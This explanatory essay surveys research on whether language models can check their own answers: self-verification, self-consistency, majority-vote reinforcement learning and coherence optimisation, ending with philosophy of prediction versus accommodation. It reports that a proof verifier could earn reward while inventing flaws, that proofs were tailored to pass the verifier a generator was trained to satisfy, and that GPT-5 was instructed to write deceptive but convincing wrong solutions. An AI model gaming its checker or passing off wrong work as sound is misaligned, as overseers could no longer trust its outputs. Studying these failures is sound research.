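| Only an instruction to verify every move | 55.2% | 64.0% |
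| Only an instruction to verify the plan by reasoning | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Self-checking achieved almost nothing with the least specific instruction, which is similar to the early findings. The models dated from October 2024. The same method helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did not improve the results of a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, on Blocksworld.

The checking prompt that gave the best results included eight worked examples whose verdicts a conventional program had confirmed. This outside help doesn't explain the gain, because on the larger problems the model did about as well without the examples (79.5%) as with them (79.7%). Majority voting over five checks raised the score to 84.6%, so the repeated verdicts were at least partly independent. Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model accepted.

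Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found more ability to self-correct than the early work suggested. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they planted errors in models' written reasoning. A range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because a model that would never have made the error itself has not learned anything false that would lead it to accept the error.

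### When strong models check themselves

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured the *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example at the start of this section, the gain is 78% − 60%, or 18 percentage points.

Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when it checked those of a model from another family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A separate round of self-checking brought almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two families trained to reason at length before answering.

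One explanation is that these models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", a rough sign of self-checking. The phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

The earlier example shows why a further check would then add little evidence. Of 100 wrong drafts, 30 contain mistakes the model never catches, and 70 contain mistakes it misses one time in seven. If the model discards every draft it rejects, 40 wrong ones remain, and a second check passes about 31 of them. If the second check also passes every right answer that survived the first, passing it has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favor of the answer being right. The model is as good at checking as before, but the first check has already removed most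 of the mistakes it can catch.

In a comparison of 12 models, pairs whose solutions were closer in meaning also accepted more of each other's wrong answers. Some of the advantage of checking another family's answers may come from how difficult the mistakes are to catch. Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems, whereas weaker models also make easy mistakes that any checker can catch more easily. The gain from checking also can't exceed the share of answers that were wrong to begin with, which is smaller for a strong model.

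### Training a model to find its own mistakes

The Chinese company DeepSeek set out to train a model that judges its own mathematical proofs strictly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that at first, when they asked the model for a proof and an assessment together, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier could easily find flaws.

They had trained that verifier on experts' judgements. Mathematicians scored a set of computer-written proofs, giving 1 to a proof that was complete and rigorous, 0.5 to one with minor errors, and 0 to one that was fundamentally flawed. The verifier earned rewards for predicting these scores, but it could predict a low score correctly while inventing the flaws it reported. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train another model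 to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Adding this model's verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the same model, from 0.85 to 0.96.

Finally, they trained the generator to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the assessment made up the other 24%. If the proof was worthless, the generator could still earn the 24% by admitting the flaws, but earned nothing by claiming the proof was correct.

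As the proofs became harder to judge, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real. A proof with no confirmed flaw counted as correct. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers say spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

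For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best. It continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for a maximum of 16 rounds. Experts marked the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

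The model had no outside tool or answer key to guide it while it worked on these problems, so it was genuinely checking itself, though it had learned to do this partly from the experts' labels. The competition results are also more convincing than those of some other tests because experts marked the proofs. In those other tests, Shao and colleagues marked the proofs with their own verifier, which they had trained the generator to satisfy, so the proofs were to some extent tailored to pass.

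The results don't show how strongly 64 passes out of 64 indicate that a proof is correct. The model's proofs passed all 64 checks on all 20 problems it fully solved, and on the other four it typically identified real flaws in its proofs. But four failures are too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks. Even if 40% of wrong proofs did, there would be a 13% chance that none of the four did.

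### When checking is easier than answering

A completed Sudoku can be checked by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, whereas solving one can take a long search. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions that call for factual or specialist knowledge. Checking also had little advantage when the task was to multiply two large tables of numbers, because the obvious way to check the product is to multiply again.

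An easy check helps only if the model carries it out. A program can check a graph colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, but GPT-4's critiques often referred to links that weren't in the graph and gave points the wrong colours. When given correct Game of 24 expressions, GPT-4 got 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% of them correct. The step-by-step prompt for Blocksworld probably worked because it made the model go through the moves instead of giving an overall impression.

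A model that has to check a fact from memory has no such procedure. The model that called aluminium the lightest structural metal would judge that answer using the same wrong information. Asking it to list the metals and their densities could help if it had learned the densities correctly, because the check would then rely on different information from the answer. If its information about magnesium is also wrong, the check will confirm the mistake.

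The average pass rate for wrong answers can hide this difference. In the opening example, suppose that 30% of the wrong answers are false beliefs, which always pass the check, and 70% are slips, of which one in seven passes. On questions where the model's only errors are slips, a pass has a ratio of 0.95/(1/7), or about 6.7. Where its only errors are false beliefs, the ratio is 0.95/1, so a pass is no evidence that the answer is right. Applying the average ratio of 2.4 to every question would mean trusting the model too little on the first kind of question and too much on the second.

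### Agreement between generator and evaluator

Developers often have a model review what it has written, assuming that it applies the same standards when writing and reviewing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this assumption in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, using ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. In each test, they asked a model to produce something with a specified property, then asked the same model in a separate request whether the output had that property. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the rewritten question.

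The researchers adjusted the agreement rates so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged it, but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test. Scores also differed between models, and performance on the original questions did not explain them.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared agreement with medical mistakes. They recorded how often each model repeated physician-confirmed errors that models had made in realistic cases. The analysis covered 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, such as asthma or triage. Models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on a standard medical test. In their statistical model, a 0.2 increase in agreement corresponded to about 1.25 times the odds of repeating a mistake.

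The 440 combinations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover 49 concepts and therefore only nine or ten models. When the researchers allowed for correlation between results from the same model, the p-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036. Such corrections can still understate the uncertainty when there are so few models. Some of the models are also closely related, since four of the original ten came from OpenAI.

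Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If nine unrelated models showed a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93. Any other trait that differs between the models could also produce the association. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would agree with itself on many of the tests, and it might also approve incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. The association weakened substantially when they left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

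Within a single model, higher agreement on a concept did not predict more mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). A hospital that uses one model therefore couldn't use agreement scores to decide whether to trust the model more on asthma than on epilepsy. The study also doesn't provide a likelihood ratio for a model's approval of a particular answer, because it measured agreement and mistakes on different outputs. Its results still give developers a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone.

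### Coherent explanations

People often trust an answer more when it comes with a coherent explanation. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), Chacón Sartori tested whether a language model's explanations were correct when its actions succeeded. In one task, the model chose settings to make a program run faster and explained why they should help. In the other, it adjusted the training of a neural network. He counted an action as successful if performance improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted.

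| Task | Actions that worked | Explanations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training neural networks | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model said that its changes would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, and the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed why a training run had become unstable, but its remedy raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17.

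Chacón Sartori suggests that the model explained neural networks better because it could observe the relevant causes more directly. The two tasks also differed in the number of settings and in how much established advice the model could have learned. He estimates that the percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points, because a measurement may change by coincidence or miss a real cause.

He treated every explanation as coherent, without measuring coherence, because the required format made the model connect an observation, a hypothesis and an action. The study therefore shows that coherent explanations can often be wrong, but it can't show whether incoherent ones would have been wrong more often.

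In one test, Mancoridis and Hitzig told models to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that it was wrong, and then asked the same models to judge the result. The verdicts matched the instructions 79% of the time on average, but only 47% of the time for GPT-5, where guessing would give 50%. Either GPT-5 often failed to write a wrong explanation when told to, or it often failed to recognise one it had written.

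## Making a model agree with itself

Researchers have tried to increase consistency as well as measure it, either by adjusting a model's answers until they agree or by training the model to agree with itself. Both methods may improve the answers, but because they directly produce consistency, that consistency is weaker evidence that the answers are correct.

### Forecasts that obey the laws of probability

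We can't score a forecast about 2028 until then, but we can already check whether it is consistent with the same model's other forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops ten such checks, building on the approach of Fluri and colleagues. The simplest tests whether the probabilities a model gives to an event happening and not happening sum to one.

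Suppose a model gives a bill a 50% chance of becoming law and a 60% chance of failing. A trader could sell the model two tickets, one for 50 cents that pays $1 if the bill becomes law and one for 60 cents that pays $1 if it fails. Exactly one of them pays out, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader can guarantee in this way. In their version the model's prices shift as the trader deals, and the profit from forecasts x and y for an event and its opposite is

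−2 ln[√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)].

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a score of 0.057 because the difference between an 11% chance and a 1% chance is worth more to a trader than the difference between 50% and 40%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

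The researchers then tested whether models that fail more checks also forecast worse. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One set of questions came from two forecasting websites and the other from news articles, and all the events came after the models' training. The table gives the correlation between a model's violations and its Brier score for six of the ten checks. The second column shows whether a model that always answers 50% would pass each check.

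| Check | Does "always 50%" pass? | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" sum to one | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording A leaves its probability unchanged | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
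| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The lazy model passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the rule for "A and B" because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy, which makes sense if passing a check is informative only when it is hard to do without knowing anything. The pattern is less clear on the website questions.

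The combined checks correlated only slightly more strongly with the models' Brier scores than did the models' error rate on a test of college-level knowledge, which had a correlation of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. A second way of measuring violations, which allows for random variation in the forecasts, raised the combined checks' correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations also compare whole models, so they can help someone choose a forecaster but don't show whether a particular forecast is right.

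Since the more consistent models forecast better, the researchers tried to improve a model by removing its inconsistencies. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini for the chances of an event and its opposite, then replaced both answers with the consistent pair that a trader would bet on. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.45 and 0.55. Up to four rounds of this made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks.

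Arithmetic partly explains the disappointing results. If two forecasts of the same event differ by d, the Brier score of their average is d²/4 better than the average of their scores. A difference of 0.1 therefore improves the score by 0.0025, a hundredth of the lazy model's score. Averaging also leaves any error that both forecasts share. If well-informed people would give the event a 90% chance, averaging forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 gives 0.45, which is still far too low.

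### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The program usually scores outputs by comparing them with known answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a vote instead. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. An answer scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. After each round of training, the model answers again, so the labels can change as the model does.

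The researchers trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then scored it on the same test. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
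| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, one of these models did nearly as well as when the researchers trained it with the correct answers. Training on one test also improved its scores on the others, so it had learned more than the majority answers to that test's questions. On AMC, the smallest model's answers after training were, on average, more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Voting alone can't produce that gain, because it doesn't change which answer the model favours. Training on questions where the vote is right can change how the model answers the others.

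Some of the gain may have come from learning to stop and state an answer rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smallest model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71% of these problems. Its accuracy on the hardest problems, where learning to stop would help less, rose from 22% to 39%.

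Zuo and colleagues also examined why the method worked on AIME, where the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on only 37% of the questions. They found that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the total. A wrong answer that differs from the label correctly gets a reward of 0, even if the label is also wrong.

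That figure makes the method look better than it is. Suppose that 17 of 100 answers agree on the same wrong number, 3 are right and the other 80 are scattered wrong answers. The 80 scattered answers correctly earn 0, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But only the 17 matching wrong answers earn a reward, so training on this question reinforces a mistake. Any overall improvement in the model has to come from other questions or from general habits such as finishing its answers.

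A simplified example shows how such training affects agreement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. Suppose also that the most common answer to each question always wins the vote, that each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5, and that training on one question doesn't affect the others.

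| Rounds of training | Accuracy of one answer | Five samples all give the favoured answer, if it is right | The same, if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 8% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 66% | 66% | 54% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 69% | 94% | 92% | 1.0 |

The training is worthwhile because it raises accuracy from 48% to 69%. But it also makes agreement nearly useless as evidence of correctness, because the model now repeats its wrong answers almost as reliably as its right ones. Someone who used agreement to catch errors before the training would need another method afterwards.

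### Labels that predict one another

Voting considers one question at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which defeated its own method with poems about the sun, also uses the connections between questions. Its method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a set of unlabelled claims and looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

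where α is a weight that the researchers set between 20 and 50. To calculate mutual predictability, a program hides one label, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the results. A contradiction occurs when, for example, the labels call two different answers to one sum correct.

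Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the program starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. To help it escape a poor start, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on the labels the program found.

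The table compares the result with fine-tuning on external labels. These labels came from the benchmark, except for the chatbot replies, which were labeled according to one person's preferences.

| Task | Labels from outside | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |
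| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Contrast-consistent search, which uses only the rule about negation, reached 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. The researchers at first thought their results were too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran everything again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on another model. They can't rule out that the Llama models' training data included some of the test answers.

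They also used a variant of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers used those labels to build the reward for reinforcement learning. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a closely related model, so they may partly reflect preferences that the two models share.

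The rule against contradictions mattered more on some tasks than on others. Labels are easy to predict when every claim has the same one, and without the rule the search almost always ended this way on the chatbot replies but rarely on TruthfulQA. The researchers say mutual predictability contributed most to the results, because it covers many loose connections that nobody could write down as rules.

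An example from the paper's appendix shows how the method distinguishes correct labels from incorrect ones. It uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions leaves four ways to label them. The labels fit together best in the two that treat lying and cheating alike, either both as harmful or both as harmless. The method selects the labelling with both as harmful only because of what the model has already learned about the word "harmless".

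### Where the truth comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turned this observation into a theory. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to somebody who has the same model, so the more coherent the answers are, the more the model can compress them.

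In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. For burgers, 35% use mustard and 35% use something else. For fries, 35% use ketchup and 35% use something else. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food. But only 17.5% of people combine mustard with ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers, at 1.7 bits against 2.5 for mustard and ketchup.

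Compressible answers are easier to trust for the same reason as a cipher with few keys. Only about 2ᵏ sets of answers have descriptions of k bits, so when k is small, there are few wrong sets that could match the known answers by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove that if N randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those questions differs from accuracy on all questions by at most

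√[(2k + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is 15 percentage points for a 20-bit description and 45 for a 200-bit one. The formula gives no guarantee without known answers, however short the description is.

Qiu and colleagues think the known answers enter through pretraining, when a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. They prove that the best guarantee of this type, a worst-case lower bound on accuracy, comes from measuring coherence with the model that most closely matches the source of the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest match available. Another method might still do better in practice, and they haven't run that comparison. Their explanation of why optimising coherence alone should work, with no known answers in the objective, is a conjecture.

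They also address the objection that a conspiracy theory can be as coherent as the truth. They reply that coherence depends on a model that has already read a great deal of text. Most coherent falsehoods contradict that text, so they take more bits to describe, and models that reason better will notice subtler contradictions. They concede that this may not be enough to single out one set of answers.

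The reply works for falsehoods that the training text contradicts, but it is less convincing for those the text repeats, such as the claim that aluminium is the lightest structural metal. The score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, seems to count against this worry. Perhaps the model had also learned which beliefs people call misconceptions. But the right answers in the test may share some other feature, such as cautious wording, and Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other questions.

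In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, coherence exposed deliberate falsehoods. GPT-5 solved groups of about five related mathematics problems, either honestly or under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it was given them one at a time. But the honest solutions in a group helped to predict one another more than the deceptive ones did.

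The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that making falsehoods plausible across many related questions would amount to telling the truth. GPT-5 was instructed to make each false solution convincing, but not to make the solutions consistent with one another, so they weren't written to pass this check. A generator that wrote its solutions to pass it would probably score higher.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

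A model rewarded for matching the majority vote of its own answers can earn the highest possible reward by answering "7" to every question, because every answer then matches the majority answer. The reward doesn't favour correct answers over any others the model gives consistently, so training helps only if the answers improve on the way to complete agreement, or if training stops before the model gets there.

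Qiu and colleagues repeatedly had a small Llama model answer school mathematics questions again with its other answers in the prompt, to make the whole set more coherent. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but often wrong. The researchers then drew half of the new answers using the original prompt, which made collapse less common. After 40 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6% on these questions and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate ones.

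The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so stopping earlier might help, but finding the best round requires the correct answers, and the highest of 40 fluctuating scores is partly luck. The researchers also noticed that after many rounds the text sometimes read unnaturally, although it still scored well on automated tests. They recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, which someone has to measure by other means.

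Several recent papers describe weaknesses in majority rewards. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward, so its share of the vote grows from one round to the next. It proposes verifying answers with outside tools before counting them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the vote for discarding everything except the winning answer, which on hard problems may reflect a systematic bias.

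*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that weak majorities amplify noise. Its method therefore rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses labels that mark answers as wrong. A strict threshold keeps out lucky guesses but lets through errors that a model repeats in every sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have documented such training collapsing, and that there is still no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

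The clearest reversal comes from the charts that Khanbayov and Kurban redrew in eight styles. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers to 250 charts of five types, such as bar charts and scatter plots, and held out 100 pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. Kaya and colleagues had reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar procedure with natural images. Khanbayov and Kurban did five runs, three on one set of charts with different random seeds and one on each of two other sets. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

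| Run | Trained types, one answer | Trained types, vote of eight | Other types, one answer | Other types, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, seed A | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| First set, seed B | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| First set, seed C | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Second set | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Third set | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

On the chart types that the researchers kept out of training, the model agreed with itself more after training in every run and was right less often. On the types it trained on, agreement became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all five runs, as the simplified model above would predict. Surprisingly, agreement became better at this on the types kept out of training. Results for scatter plots, which the model often misread to begin with, show how much the outcome depended on the particular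 charts. Accuracy on them hardly changed in the three runs on the first set but fell from at least 20% to 6% or less in the other two.

This is one model with one training recipe. Training on a few hundred charts of other types could have caused the large losses on pie charts and logarithmic axes even if every label had been correct. Running the same procedure with correct labels would show how much of the loss comes from the majority answers.

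Training on the majority failed here and succeeded on AIME, even though the chart model's votes were right more often before training, about 70% of the time against 37% for the mathematics model. The two models differed more in how their wrong answers were distributed. On AIME the wrong answers were scattered, so no single mistake got many votes. On a typical misread chart, one wrong answer accounted for about three-quarters of the errors, which is also why the threshold for trusting a majority was so high.

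The GPQA results fit this explanation. Each question has four options, so wrong answers can't scatter much, and rewarding the majority answer changed scores by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. But GPQA also depends more on knowledge than the mathematics tests do, and a model can't learn new facts from its own majority answers. The chart and mathematics studies also used different training methods. Zuo and colleagues kept taking new votes as the model improved, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban trained their model on a fixed set of labels, so it couldn't revise the wrong ones.

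What the model already knows affects the results in all of these studies. Zuo and colleagues found smaller gains on harder problems and attributed this to a lack of prior knowledge, which is also why internal coherence maximization failed on the poems about the sun. In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, the potential loss of accuracy has no upper limit when the new questions have nothing in common with what the model learned before. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use these methods in a new or specialised field, where correct answers are scarce and training text probably is too.

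## Tests that the generator could not prepare for

A *held-out relation* is an expected relation that played no part in producing the output. The generator can't have built the output to satisfy it, so a wrong output is again likely to fail it. For example, the program that invents missing card digits then calculates the check digit, so all its wrong numbers pass the checksum. Suppose the damaged record also shows a second check digit, which the issuer calculated with a different formula and the program ignored. A correct number always matches this digit, and a wrong one matches one time in ten. Among 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong numbers, all the correct ones and 100 of the wrong ones match. A match therefore raises the probability that a number is correct from 0.5 to 0.91, as the first check digit did for the clerk's copies.

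The program must not have used the held-out relation to produce its numbers. If there is a 5% chance that it used the second formula after all, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 6.9. The check also becomes weak if somebody gives the program a list of the numbers that failed and it generates new digits until they match, because nearly all of its wrong numbers will then pass.

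### Predicting data and accommodating them

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question, whether evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls Whewell's side *predictivism*.

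Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a theory accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without that design. By this definition, a theory can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but it seems to have played no part in constructing general relativity, so the theory counts as predicting it.

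Patrick Maher argues for the value of prediction with an example about coin flips. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both forecast heads for the last flip, but hardly anyone would trust them equally. Someone guessing would get all 99 flips right with probability 1/2⁹⁹. Even if the prior odds that the second person had a reliable method were only one to a trillion, they are now about 6 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour. The first person's recital is no evidence of a method, because they would have got the 99 results right with or without one.

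In Marc Lange's variation, the 99 flips alternate between heads and tails. If both people continue the pattern, their forecasts of the last flip seem about equally good. Lange concluded that what matters is whether a theory's parts are connected or form an arbitrary list. A successful prediction suggests that they are connected, but an obvious pattern shows this without any prediction. John Worrall rejects Lange's diagnosis in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) and regards Maher's account as a less than optimal version of his own.

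Worrall notes that theories usually have a core idea and some adjustable quantities. The core of the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two narrow slits and measure the spacing of the bright bands on a screen. If the slits are 0.2 mm apart, the screen is a metre away and the bands are 2.95 mm apart, the wavelength is 0.2 × 2.95/1,000 mm, or 590 nanometres. A different spacing would have given a different wavelength, so the measurement doesn't support the wave theory itself. It supports the figure of 590 nanometres, but only for someone who already has reason to accept the theory.

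Once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, the theory implies that a single slit 0.1 mm wide will produce its first dark bands 5.9 mm from the centre of the screen. If they appear there, the result supports both the wavelength figure and the core idea, because the theory had no free quantity left that could be adjusted to fit a different result. In Worrall's view, this support depends on whether anyone needed the data to construct the theory, which is a matter of logic and not of the theorist's biography.

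### Fitting too closely

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), argue that accommodation is risky when data are noisy. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Such a curve is *overfitted* and tends to predict new measurements badly. A polynomial of degree nine or lower can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions, whatever process produced them.

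A result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gives the price of this flexibility. An estimate of how well a family of curves will predict is

log P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities. Suppose a straight line, with k = 2, gives a logarithm of −12, and a more flexible curve, with k = 9, gives −7. The flexible curve fits better, but its score is −16 against −14 for the line, so the line is the better bet for new data.

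In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of the data. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data. If the theories or the methods behind them are unknown, Penny's successful predictions are evidence against overfitting in a way that Annie's fit to the data is not.

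Peter Lipton described a less mathematical version of the risk, in which a theorist under pressure to explain an awkward result may fudge the theory. Phlogiston was a substance that burning objects supposedly gave off. When chemists found that some substances gained weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Critics could see that this fit poorly with everything else they knew about matter. Theorists are often bad judges of their own fudges, so it helps if others know when a theorist was fitting a theory to a known result, because they can then look for fudges.

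### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo thinks the ban on using data twice forbids the wrong thing. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), she requires that the data fit the hypothesis and that such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets the second condition *severe*. In the terms of Bayes' rule, a severe test has a low P(pass | incorrect), although Mayo's approach doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses.

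Mayo's example is a dent in her own car. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and found one belonging to a man called Smith. When the police had him reverse into her car, the fit was perfect, and there were silver paint chips on his tail fin. Mayo had used the dent to arrive at the hypothesis that Smith was responsible, but it was still good evidence against him, because an innocent driver's car was unlikely to match so well.

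A class's average exam score is an even simpler case. A teacher calculates the average from the students' scores, so it is certain to fit them, whatever they are. But it can't fit them and be false, because there is only one correct average. Mayo argues that opponents of double use confuse a guarantee that a claim will fit the data, whatever the data are, with a guarantee that it will fit whether or not it is true.

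A researcher who tests 20 unrelated factors and reports whichever one correlates with an illness has also used the data to choose the hypothesis, but in this case the method would probably have produced something to report even if no factor had any effect. At the usual threshold, each factor would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

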